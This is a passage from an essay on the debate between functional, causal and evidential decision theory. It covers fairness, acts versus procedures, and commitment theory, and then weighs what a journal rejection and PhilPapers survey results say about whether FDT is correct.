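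Much therefore depends on what counts as fair. Schwarz asked what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. If it means that her behaviour is evidence of the outcome, evidential agents will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He could find a reading on which FDT agents do better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thought it "tailored to FDT". MacAskill reached a similar conclusion. Each theory's supporters say that their own recommendation maximises expected utility, but they calculate it differently.

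Demski agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" on fairness, and proposed defining it using the single-player games in which updateless decision theory picks the best plan as judged from the start. Such a game can be drawn as a tree of moves by the agent and by chance. Game theorists often also require a plan to remain the best at every later point in the tree. Demski's proposal drops that requirement, so it allows a plan that includes taking the bomb. He argued that nobody can write down an unfair problem in this form, because payoffs depend on the moves made and not on the theory behind them.

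This proposal improves on the paper by replacing an intuition about fairness with a definition. But the best plan depends on how the tree is drawn. The tree gives FDT's answer in Bomb only if it treats the simulation's choice as an earlier move by the agent herself, made at a point she can't tell apart from her real choice. A causal theorist would instead draw the prediction as a chance event that is already settled, which makes taking Right the best plan. The proposal shows exactly what FDT agents are best at, but it assumes the dependence that causal theorists deny.

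Demski also argued that the theories do not have an equal claim to be best. If causal or evidential agents could choose which theory to follow in later problems, they would choose FDT over their own for many of the cases in the paper, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. Many causal theorists would accept this but deny that it settles how to act. MacAskill, for example, distinguishes which agent it is best to be from which act is right.

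Schwarz doubted that a designer would need FDT even to build a successful agent. An agent who follows causal decision theory will refuse a blackmailer if she is proud and would rather be exposed than submit. Two agents who follow the theory will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they care about each other's prison sentences. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought situations like that practically never arise. The commenter of October 2022 objected that this argument blurs the difference between what an agent wants and how she pursues it. He compared decision problems to the small tests programmers run on their code, and said a good theory should pass them however contrived they are. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

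A month later Schwarz considered a case that made him less confident that such problems are rare. Three pilots with the same information vote on whether to continue a flight, and the majority decides. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something has gone wrong and the plane should land. Causal decision theory therefore seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, although everything is almost certainly fine and all three would do better to vote to continue. Schwarz found this perplexing and noted that such a case seems relatively easy to set up. He did not think it helped FDT. An aircraft's controls must respond to its actual position and speed, and he suspected that a theory on which acts are evaluated as if the past were different would do even worse at flying it.

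## Were philosophers and alignment researchers asking the same question?

MacAskill could accept that an FDT agent is a good agent to be and still deny that she acts correctly when she takes the box with the bomb. This suggests that the whole dispute may arise because philosophers want to know which acts are rational, while people who work on AI want to know how to design something that chooses well. If so, each side has criticised the other for failing to answer a question the other was not trying to answer. Several people in the debate have taken this view, but Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected it, and the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares gives it little support.

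### Standards and procedures

MacAskill used chess to explain the difference between a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right or rational, even if nobody deliberates by it, while a decision procedure is the method an agent actually uses to choose. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player who thinks about nothing else will play badly. She does better with a decision procedure that includes advice such as opening with the king's pawn and not bringing her queen out too early.

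Moral philosophers rely on this distinction when they discuss utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Someone might do less good after learning that utilitarianism is true, because she comes across as using others as means to an end. A person might also act rightly by its standard every time without ever having heard of it. A utilitarian can therefore advise people to follow rules such as "almost never lie" without changing her mind about what makes an act right.

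Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism assesses acts indirectly. It looks for the set of rules with the best consequences and counts an act as right if it conforms to them, even when a different act would do more good. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill said he could not tell whether FDT was meant to assess acts, agents or procedures. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, and then judging her acts by whether they conformed to it. On that reading, FDT is an indirect theory of acts, like Hooker's. Causal and evidential decision theory assess acts directly, so MacAskill found it odd that a whole paper compared the three as rivals.

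MacAskill also doubted that FDT would be the best decision procedure. Nobody has time to consider every possible act and every state of the world before each choice. He said he is very glad that he doesn't use any of the three theories to make decisions himself, and that he nearly always relies on rough rules that take far less calculation. He expected the best procedure for an AI to be similarly messy, and to depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

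### Why a causal decision theorist might build a one-boxing machine

In November 2019, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Buck Shlegeris why academic decision theorists were sceptical of MIRI's theories. Shlegeris said he understood the criticisms by MacAskill and Schwarz but found them unpersuasive, which left him in the awkward position of disagreeing with the most obvious experts. He said Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had eased some of his concern. By Shlegeris's account, Christiano thought that the two sides disagreed mostly about which questions decision theory should answer, and that updateless theories were obviously better suited to building AI than causal or evidential decision theory.

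Shlegeris suspected this was too charitable to the philosophers. He wanted to hear whether sceptics of updateless theories agreed that nobody should build an AI that follows causal decision theory.

Ben Garfinkel, who had published an essay called *Realism and Rationality* that September, replied that he agreed. He described himself as fairly sympathetic to causal decision theory but did not think people should build AI systems that consistently do what it recommends. He knew a few other people who favoured the theory and did not think any of them wanted to build such systems either, though he admitted the sample was small.

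Garfinkel explained his position by separating two things people call "CDT". R_CDT is the claim that an act is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is a procedure that performs only acts that are rational under R_CDT. He thought philosophers usually mean R_CDT and AI safety researchers usually mean P_CDT. A person can accept R_CDT and reject P_CDT because building a machine is itself an act, and building one that follows P_CDT may not have the best expected effects.

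Suppose an engineer who accepts R_CDT has to build a machine to play Newcomb's problem for her. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, will inspect the finished machine before filling the boxes. As in the original problem, the expected payoff is $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. But here the engineer's design causes the prediction, so causal decision theory tells her to build a one-boxer. When the machine later leaves $1,000 behind, she can say without contradiction that its act is irrational and that she was right to build it.

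The result changes if the predictor studied the engineer herself and filled the boxes before work on the machine began. The design can no longer affect what is in box B, so a two-boxing machine will earn $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, and under R_CDT she should build that one. If the predictor relied on an accurate model of how she decides, then under FDT she should still build the one-boxer. The two standards can therefore differ on which machine to build as well as on which act is rational. Garfinkel at first expected them to agree in most cases, but later in the discussion he became less sure and accepted that they might diverge when agents could cooperate without any causal contact.

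If the standards mostly agree about design, AI researchers have little reason to settle which is correct, and Garfinkel concluded that they probably did not need to engage much with the academic literature. But he thought that writers on AI safety sometimes overlooked the distinction themselves. The FDT paper seemed to be written for philosophers, and its abstract referred to normative principles, so he found it understandable that philosophers had read it as a theory of which acts are rational and criticised it as such.

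### Bensinger's case that there is one question

Bensinger thought philosophers and alignment researchers were working on the same subject. In his view, asking what makes a decision good in an AI is the same question as asking what makes one good in a brain. He compared this to arithmetic, whose rules are the same for people and calculators even though they work out sums differently.

He also denied that MIRI's researchers were interested only in procedures, and said their main concern was the criterion of rightness. They had called the theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic", he said, because they cared about which output an agent produces, not the steps that lead to it.

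Garfinkel agreed about brains and computers but said he meant to distinguish a claim about what is rational from a process for making choices. He then formulated a claim, which he called R_UDT, that would put MIRI in direct conflict with most philosophers. Under R_UDT, an act is rational only if the best procedure would choose it, where the best procedure is the one that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it consistently all her life. He said that academic decision theorists should care a lot about whether R_UDT is true.

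The discussion then turned to which claim is correct, and two principles came into conflict. One is that a correct theory should not be *self-effacing*, which is philosophers' term for a theory that recommends that people stop following it. Causal decision theory violates this principle because it recommends that an agent who expects to meet predictors become someone who one-boxes. The other principle, which Garfinkel called "Don't Make Things Worse", is that it is never rational to make a choice that will definitely make things worse. FDT violates it in MacAskill's Bomb case.

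Garfinkel gave more weight to the second principle, though he admitted that he was relying on intuition. He pointed out that moral philosophers seldom reject a theory for being self-effacing. Many think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because people who constantly calculate utility do less good, but they do not conclude that it is false.

Bensinger thought self-effacement did more damage to causal decision theory than to utilitarianism. A utilitarian who adopts rules of thumb is still trying to achieve utilitarian ends, whereas a causal agent who can rewrite herself has reason to give up causal reasoning altogether in future dilemmas. People who work on these theories call her new rule "son of CDT". It differs from FDT because rewriting herself can affect only what happens afterwards, so she will respond to predictors who study her after the rewrite and ignore any who studied her before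 it.

Bensinger illustrated the oddity of son of CDT with a woman who adopts the rule at age 20 and later has to decide whether to vote, as do her like-minded friends. She would take account of a similarity in outlook that they developed the summer after her birthday, but not one from the summer before. He saw no principled reason for the cutoff. Garfinkel doubted that she would take account of either. Rewriting her own rule would not cause her friends to vote, so she would have no causal reason to adopt a rule that gave their similarity any weight. If Garfinkel is right, son of CDT is less arbitrary than Bensinger supposed, but further from FDT.

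Another commenter asked what was left to dispute, if anything, once both sides had agreed that causal decision theory never makes things worse and that updateless decision theory is the better general policy. He suggested that perhaps no criterion of rightness has all the properties people want, and there is no single correct one. He compared this to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no system for combining ranked votes can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Garfinkel thought this was possible, and noted that academic decision theorists would then be debating a question without an answer. But he preferred to keep believing that there is a correct criterion and to drop the requirement that it recommend itself.

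Bensinger quoted Christiano's suggestion that there was little real disagreement here. Christiano thought most causal decision theorists would say that a person who can stop doing the right thing should stop. Bensinger replied that philosophers who feel trapped in this way could escape by finding the mistake in the reasoning behind their idea of rationality. He considered looking for such hidden assumptions ordinary philosophical work.

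### MacAskill's global theory

MacAskill thought that philosophers could keep their standard for acts and still say what FDT's supporters want to say about agents. He granted that academic decision theorists say little about what sort of agent to become, and he considered the rationalist community's interest in this question distinctive and good. He proposed *global expected utility theory*, which says that the right act, rule, character or anything else a person might evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. He favoured a causal version, which he called Global CDT.

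Under Global CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, provided that the other player would not put the money to good use. But a cooperator is still the right sort of person to be if the agent will play repeatedly, if people will deal with her only when she has cooperated before, or if they can tell what sort of person she is. MacAskill said similar things are true of blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He rejected the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when the act is irrational and the disposition that leads to it is rational.

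This theory recovers much of FDT's practical appeal without requiring anyone to suppose that a piece of mathematics is false. But it ranks characters by their effects, so its recommendations depend on timing. In Newcomb's problem, it favors being a one-boxer before the predictor has examined the agent and a two-boxer after the predictor has left, while FDT recommends one-boxing at both times. The theories also disagree about a single game against a psychological twin who can't observe the agent. Becoming a cooperator would not cause the twin to cooperate, so Global CDT recommends being a defector.

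Elias Schmied objected that Global CDT fails in situations that nobody anticipated. Suppose a person first hears about counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed, when the predictor is already asking her to pay. A disposition to pay can now only cost her $100, so Global CDT gives her no reason to acquire one. An updateless agent would still pay, because she judges the policy by the odds before the toss.

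### What Yudkowsky and Soares claimed

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory of rational choice as well as a design for agents. If it were only a design, it would be no objection that FDT recommends irrational acts. Their paper is subtitled *A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality*, and in the abstract they describe FDT as a view about "the normative principle for action". When an agent who follows causal decision theory declines to pay $1 for a coin that would give her an even chance of escaping Death, they call her behaviour "wildly irrational". They also report that James Joyce accepted, in a 2015 conversation, that a rational agent's advice to herself can change over time as causal decision theory implies, and they say they disagree with him. Causal decision theorists therefore had good reason to read these claims as a challenge.

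Yudkowsky and Soares also write about procedures, often in the same passage. They prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if the best theory of how to act endorses it. They note that the formula for evidential decision theory can be read as a constraint on how an agent evaluates her options, as advice about what she needs to know, or as an algorithm that a person could follow or an engineer could program. They do not choose between these readings, so MacAskill's uncertainty about what FDT assesses was reasonable.

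Proponents of functional decision theory argue that if it is rational to commit to something in advance, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. A philosopher who separates standards for judging acts from procedures for choosing them will accept that the commitment is rational but deny that the later act is. The two sides disagree about whether the merits of a commitment also justify the act, and they would still disagree if they used the word "rational" in the same way.

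A case they call the mechanical blackmail shows how much depends on that step. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, the blackmailer can't stop it herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. The expected losses are:

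Being an agent who pays: $1,000

Being an agent who refuses: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

MacAskill could agree that it is better to be an agent who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an FDT agent refuses even while she holds the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged her. She will then lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. They justify this by saying it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who makes such decisions, but they recommend the act itself.

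Academic readers took FDT to be a theory of rational choice, as its proponents had presented it. Schwarz described the paper's driving intuition as the thought that decision theorists have been wrong about these cases and that the supposedly irrational choice is actually rational. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* introduces causal and evidential decision theory as the leading "theories of rational action" and offers FDT as a way to solve the counterexamples to both. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, mention FDT among the theories that share evidential decision theory's verdict on Newcomb's problem.

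The claim that FDT answers a different question is therefore a poor defence of the paper, though it could be a good defence of a more modest theory about design. Critics can't settle the dispute by definition either. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter called this tendentious, and it does assume that a disposition's success has no bearing on whether the acts it produces are wise, which some philosophers had disputed for decades.

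### Philosophers who already judged theories by success

In 2018 the philosopher Preston Greene called decision theories "success-first" if they tie rationality closely to how well an agent fares. On this approach, a decision theorist works like an engineer when she invents a theory and like a scientist when she tests it, much as a pharmaceutical researcher tests whether a drug works. Greene found the same attitude in Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that game theorists' attention to first principles had led them to overlook rational ways of coordinating. Bensinger cited Greene's account and said MIRI's work belonged to this tradition. He added that the FDT paper had explained its place in the literature badly because it was written by AI researchers who knew less philosophy.

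David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two ways of approaching a prisoner's dilemma. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever is best for her given what others do, so she defects. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If people can judge one another's dispositions well enough, constrained maximisers gain from cooperating with each other, and straightforward maximisers miss out on those gains. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that the choices it leads to are then rational too. MacAskill rejects this inference from rational dispositions to rational choices, but FDT's supporters need it. Gauthier's argument depends on people detecting one another's dispositions, whereas an FDT agent also cooperates with a twin in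 another room who knows nothing about her choice, because both compute the same function.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is about plans that an agent carries out over time. A "resolute" agent sticks to a good plan even when, considering only what lies ahead, she would prefer to abandon it. McClennen described the book as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". A resolute hitchhiker who planned to pay the driver would pay on reaching the city, as an FDT agent would. But resoluteness requires a plan, and someone who meets Newcomb's problem without warning, after the prediction, has none. Under FDT, she should still one-box.

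Philosophers have also examined the step from a good procedure to a rational act. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. In some of them, philosophers distinguish evaluating acts from evaluating deliberative procedures, then defend acting on a beneficial procedure even when it requires a choice against the agent's present preferences. So philosophers knew the distinction that Garfinkel and MacAskill drew, and some had used it to argue for conclusions like FDT's.

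Christopher Meacham's 2010 article *Binding and Its Consequences* discusses agents who would benefit from binding themselves to future choices. Schwarz reports that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had concluded that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind herself, because it would solve several puzzles about infinite series of choices. Meacham compared this to saying that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to randomise, which he thought clearly false. He also suggested that if followers of one theory can generally expect to be richer than followers of another, this is at least some reason to prefer the first. The "cohesive" theory he considered tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, so she doesn't need the power to bind herself.

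Schmied regards this as FDT's closest academic relative and thinks the two theories recommend the same acts if they agree about what depends on what. But they may well disagree about that. Suppose an agent could have bound herself at the start of her life, and has a psychological twin she has never had contact with. If she judges binding herself by its causal effects, she will bind herself to defect against the twin, since her commitment doesn't affect what the twin does, whereas an FDT agent will cooperate.

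Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory also evaluates an act by whether it comes from a good disposition. It evaluates the disposition from a "critical point", which one of Schmied's readers explained as a cutoff for the information that counts. If the critical point comes before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, the best disposition is to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT also recommends paying, because it assesses a whole policy under the agent's initial beliefs. It therefore does not need a separate critical point for each decision.

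Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that philosophers had known for some time that an agent can do better than both causal and evidential decision theory allow. They described their contribution as a single simple rule that achieves this without special adjustments for each new problem. The main difference between their rule and the earlier theories is the idea that an agent's choice and someone else's behaviour can depend on the same computation. This idea is the most original part of FDT but also the least developed, because it lacks a worked-out method.

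### A clear advance or a new set of puzzles?

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai wrote that MIRI had perhaps "mispositioned" FDT by presenting it as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have been more interested if MIRI had said instead that this line of thought shows decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised. In his view, philosophers used to have one major open problem, the choice between causal and evidential decision theory, and now have many. Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory, which he had devised, was on the right track.

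Dai's list of open problems with updateless decision theory includes selfish preferences, which the theory cannot represent. He also mentions commitment races, in which each agent has a reason to commit before the other does, and possibly before she has thought the matter through. Another problem is that the theory assumes an agent can read her own source code and work out mathematically how her choices are related to other people's. Human beings can't do this, and Dai asked how they are supposed to reason about such relations.

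One item on the list is a difficulty for anyone who judges theories by success. Imagine a population made up mostly of updateless agents, with a few causal agents among them whom nobody can identify. Everyone plays one prisoner's dilemma with a partner chosen at random. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The updateless agents cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do, and the causal agents defect. If c is the fraction of causal agents, the expected payoffs in a large population are:

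Updateless agent: (1 − c) × $1,000,000

Causal agent: (1 − c) × $1,001,000 + c × $1,000 = (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The causal agents get $1,000 more whatever c is. A supporter of updateless decision theory can reply that if she and those who reason like her all defected, they would get only $1,000 each, so cooperating is still their best policy. But then a theory's success can't simply mean that its followers end up richer than their neighbours. Gauthier avoided this result by assuming that people can recognise likely defectors, an assumption that Dai's example removes.

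Nobody can know whether philosophers would have responded better to Dai's version, which he offered as a guess about how to gain their attention. His list also includes open questions about how to define logical dependence, so it would not have hidden the gap that Schwarz and MacAskill criticized.

### Recasting FDT as a theory of commitment

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, published in July 2026, starts by suggesting that the two camps are doing different things. He proposes to leave decision theory to the philosophers, as the study of which choices are rational. "Commitment theory" would study how people should bind their future selves to choices that will be irrational when the time comes. Schmied thinks that anyone who makes the general commitment he proposes will act as FDT recommends, without needing strange beliefs about changing the past.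 He leaves the exact scope of the commitment open and reinterprets much of the technical work on updateless theories as an attempt to define it.

The proposal separates two issues that FDT combines. The commitment concerns whether an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she made her observations. The other issue is what she should take to depend on her choice, which divides causal from evidential decision theory, and Schmied leaves it to decision theorists. His proposal may therefore make FDT's advice about the bomb easier to understand, but it doesn't explain how an agent should reason about copies of herself or about the impossible suppositions that FDT requires.

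Yudkowsky rejected the equivalence. He said that a causal agent who makes such a commitment will end up following "son of CDT", which is not FDT and loses every race to commit first. Schmied had anticipated this objection in his essay, arguing that the difference hardly matters for humans because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell, before they commit, whether they would make the commitment or adopt FDT.

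Dai did not want to give up the word "rational". He thought this kind of decision theory aimed for an account on which people should always do what is rational, and that it was too early to concede that they should force themselves to be irrational. He also worried that a more palatable framing would win converts in the short run but cause confusion later. Schmied replied that he meant the framing as a way to begin a conversation, but when Dai asked, he said he had not tried it on anyone.

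The philosopher Kenny Easwaran welcomed the idea that there are two questions. He wrote that causal decision theory is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. He said people naively assume that the rational algorithm must produce the rational act, but Newcomb problems show that it need not. He compared this to the conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs. Easwaran added that he had been hinting at this point in his academic papers on FDT, including a recent one with Levinstein and Ted Shear.

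This was a generous offer from a professional decision theorist, since it gave FDT a subject on which it could be correct, but FDT's defenders rejected it. Schmied answered that supporters of FDT and updateless decision theory do claim that the act is correct, and that he agreed with them. Yudkowsky said that Easwaran had misunderstood the theory, because an FDT agent treats her algorithm as fixed and asks what its output should be, rather than choosing among algorithms.

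Other readers objected from the opposite direction. One wrote that he would pay a few hundred dollars, and might pay more, to honour a commitment his past self would have made, but would not burn to death for it. Another thought the new framing left nothing of philosophical interest, since classical decision theory already gives FDT's advice to an agent who must choose an algorithm and then follow it. In his view, the only interesting claim had been that rationality *requires* people to think about their choices this way.

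Schmied does not want to give up that stronger claim. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which summarizes the series the essay belongs to, he says discussion should start with commitment theory. He then argues that the full view makes sense only with certain metaphysical commitments, and that those commitments are true.

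## How much does rejection by philosophers tell us about whether the theory is right?

A reader who can't settle these disputes herself may wonder whether to defer to the experts. A journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and academic decision theorists have not adopted the theory since. The journal's decision is easier to assess, because journals reject most papers.

### What one rejection can show

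Schwarz says, without giving a source, that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. If that's right, they also reject most of the good work, so a rejection is only weak evidence against a paper.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a journal accepts 15% of the papers that defend sound theories and 3% of those that defend unsound ones. A reader starts out thinking that FDT is as likely to be sound as not, and then learns that the journal rejected the paper:

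P(sound | rejected) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.47

If a journal accepted 15% of papers defending a sound theory and 3% of papers defending an unsound one, a reader who gave the theory a 50% chance of being right should lower that to about 47% after a rejection. An acceptance would have raised it to 83%. These rates are invented, but they are compatible with an overall acceptance rate of 5% if one submission in six defends a sound theory.

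Better editors would barely change this. If a journal with room for 50 papers receives 1,000, half of them sound, and accepts only sound ones, then 450 of the 950 papers it rejects are sound, which is again about 47%.

But this paper had already been revised once. Editors usually accept a larger share of revised papers than of new ones, so rejection at that stage is stronger evidence against the theory. The invitation to revise was evidence in its favor, though, and readers should count both. The table gives two invented sets of rates, both consistent with the same overall acceptance rates as before.

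| | Editors invite a revision | They then accept it | Accepted overall | Invited, then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sorting: sound theory | 25% | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Early sorting: unsound theory | 10% | 30% | 3% | 7% |
| Late sorting: sound theory | 20% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Late sorting: unsound theory | 15% | 20% | 3% | 12% |

If the editors do most of their sorting early, the invitation raises the reader's probability from 50% to 71% and the refusal lowers it to 59%, which is still higher than where she began. If they do most of it late, her probability rises to 57% and then falls to 29%. The refusal therefore lowers it by 12 points in the first case and 28 in the second, compared with three in the simple calculation. But the paper's whole history could count for or against the theory, depending on how the journal works, which nobody outside it knows.

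All these calculations assume that editors favour sound theories, which is doubtful in philosophy. Schwarz did not mark the paper down because he disagreed with FDT. Journals publish defences of both causal and evidential decision theory, and at least one of those theories is wrong. A reader who relies on the rejection should also count the *Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. At the rates in the simple calculation, the two decisions together would raise her probability that FDT is right from 50% to 81%. Hardly anyone would think a philosophical theory that likely to be true because one journal had published a defence of it. It is more sensible to conclude that both decisions were mainly about the quality of a paper.

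### How far referees agree

Only one referee is known to have published his report on the paper, and another might have given different advice. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, of how far reviewers agree about the same manuscript. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.17. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that roughly a third of the variation in ratings came from reviewers' agreement about which manuscripts were better, and about two-thirds came from disagreement. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues concluded that studies reporting a lot of it are less credible.

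Suppose that two referees each recommend 20% of the papers they read, which is another invented figure. With a kappa of 0.17, if one turns a paper down, the chance that the other recommends it drops only from 20% to 17%, and if one recommends it, that chance rises to 34%.

These results may not carry over to philosophy. Bornmann and colleagues sorted the studies into the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences, and economics and law, with no category for philosophy. Philosophers might agree with each other more than other reviewers do because they share standards of argument, or less because they have no data to check.

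Low agreement among referees is a good reason to discount a referee's recommendation, but a much weaker reason to discount his arguments, because other people can check those. For example, whether FDT meets the conditions of Joyce's representation theorem doesn't depend on what a second referee would have advised. Readers can therefore learn far more about the theory from Schwarz's published reasons than from the editors' decision.

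### A divided profession

Academic philosophers' failure to adopt FDT might be stronger evidence against it than one journal's decision, but its strength depends partly on how much they agree about decision theory. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem in a 2020 survey. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 1,785 respondents, of whom 714 skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39% favoured taking two boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and the rest gave other answers, such as being undecided.

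Specialists are less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on LessWrong by an author who favours one-boxing, broke the answers down by field. The narrower group in the table is philosophers in departments like those Bourget and Chalmers surveyed in 2009.

| Group | Number answering | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
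| Narrower group: all philosophers | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| Narrower group: decision theorists | 22 | 23% | 73% |

Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey, and 48 specialists is a small sample. Still, about 35 of them would take both boxes and about ten would take one. If the question has a right answer, a substantial number of specialists are wrong.

One-boxing is therefore a minority view among decision theorists, but a familiar one. The survey did not ask about FDT, and evidential decision theory also recommends one box, so the ten or so one-boxers can't be counted as supporters of FDT. They do show that a theory can disagree with most specialists about Newcomb's problem and still have adherents in the profession. FDT, by contrast, has no known academic adherents, even among philosophers who one-box, and that counts against it to some degree. But the survey took place only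 five months after the *Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of FDT, so few one-boxers can have examined the theory closely by then.

When philosophers are this divided, most of them may reject the true theory. The same PhilPapers survey shows this more clearly in ethics, where 32% of respondents accept or lean toward deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics. If one of these is correct, roughly two-thirds of philosophers do not endorse it. A reader who dismissed every theory that most philosophers reject would have to dismiss all three. The case against one-boxing is stronger, since nearly three-quarters of the specialists favor two-boxing.

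It is hard to tell whether that majority reflects knowledge. In the 2009 survey, the philosophy undergraduates who took a side favoured one-boxing by 40 to 35, while faculty favoured two-boxing by 292 to 198. People may learn from studying the problem that two-boxing is right. Or their teachers may pass on a mistake, or people who already favour two-boxing may be more likely to stay in the field. The survey didn't follow the same people through their training, so it can't separate these possibilities.

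*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks other fields by how much better they do at "getting more utility in Newcomb's problem". Every field listed beats decision theory by that measure. But the ranking assumes that one-boxing is correct, which is the point in dispute. A two-boxer could reverse the ranking and conclude that decision theorists do best.

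The commentary is more useful where it tests an explanation of the disagreement. Some people think that FDT's supporters identify with their algorithm, while academic decision theorists identify with their physical body. If so, decision theorists should tend to reject the view that a person survives through psychological continuity. But 67% of the 18 decision theorists who answered accepted it, compared with 44% of philosophers in the survey generally. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against this explanation, unless decision theorists hold the view without applying it to their own choices.

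### The argument over deferring to experts

The reader who asked Buck Shlegeris about academics' scepticism of MIRI's theories would have been reassured to hear of academic decision theorists who were excited about MIRI's research, or to get a compelling account of how the discipline had failed on MIRI's work specifically. The request was reasonable, because anyone whose theory is rejected by experts can blame the experts.

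Shlegeris named no sympathetic academics. He said he felt much better about disagreeing with experts when he understood their arguments and could see particular mistakes in them, as he thought he could with MacAskill and Schwarz. He also thought these two philosophers had not understood some of the arguments for FDT. But he granted that this was not obviously the right way to decide when to trust experts.

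One problem with Shlegeris's rule is that both sides can use it. Schwarz also understood much of what he was criticising and thought he could see particular mistakes. The rule helps an outsider only if she can list the experts' mistakes for others to check, and Shlegeris's answer did not list them.

Shlegeris did suggest why philosophers might go wrong. In his experience, they had been rather ineffective at answering the philosophical questions he cared about. He also borrowed a contrast that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had used to explain disagreements about quantum mechanics. Some people regard tables and chairs as real and equations as tools, while others regard the equations as real and tables and chairs as a rough description of what they imply. Shlegeris guessed that decision theorists are mostly in the first group, so they care less about writing down a rule that would work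 well in an agent built to follow it. This comes closer to what the questioner wanted because it is specifically about decision theory, but he had no evidence about what decision theorists think of equations.

In 2023 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog cited experts' low opinion of FDT as a reason not to defer to its co-author, in an essay called *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. The blogger had once greatly admired Yudkowsky and still found him persuasive on quantum physics, which the blogger knew nothing about. But on subjects the blogger did know, he nearly always found Yudkowsky's views unreasonable. He gave consciousness, animal minds and decision theory as examples. He drew on Schwarz's objections and said that FDT's faults were evident to people who knew the field. He later revised the essay because he thought its tone had not been ideal.

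It makes sense to test a writer on subjects one knows before trusting him on others, but the test works only if the supposed errors are clear. Several readers doubted that FDT was a clear error. One agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and had a poor record, but considered FDT a reasonable contribution because every decision theory has counterintuitive consequences. When Schwarz's post came out, another reader's main takeaway was that such a well-qualified philosopher thought the paper was potentially publishable.

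A further reply compared FDT with dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Yudkowsky had dismissed dualism as plainly refuted, although about a third of philosophers reject physicalism. The commenter thought the blogger was making the same mistake about FDT. In philosophy, every known view faces objections that look devastating on their own, so finding one is not enough to dismiss a view.

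Bentham's Bulldog replied that the theory was an embarrassment in any case, because Yudkowsky's credibility should suffer if he claimed to have revolutionised decision theory without noticing that he was answering a different question from everyone else. But Yudkowsky and Soares did address the philosophers' question, even if they answered it wrongly.

Another dispute was about whether anyone should criticise an author's reliability at all. *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* accepts that attacking a writer is bad form in an argument about ideas, but defends the practice when the writer's standing is the subject, as it was in the blogger's essay. It nevertheless argues that the essay failed even to lower that standing. By this rule, Yudkowsky's supposed errors about animals and consciousness are not evidence against FDT.

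The theory's reception is better evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident than that they made an egregious error. Even Demski, who defends their approach, was more troubled by counterpossibles than they were. The theory could still be true even if they were overconfident.

### Four explanations

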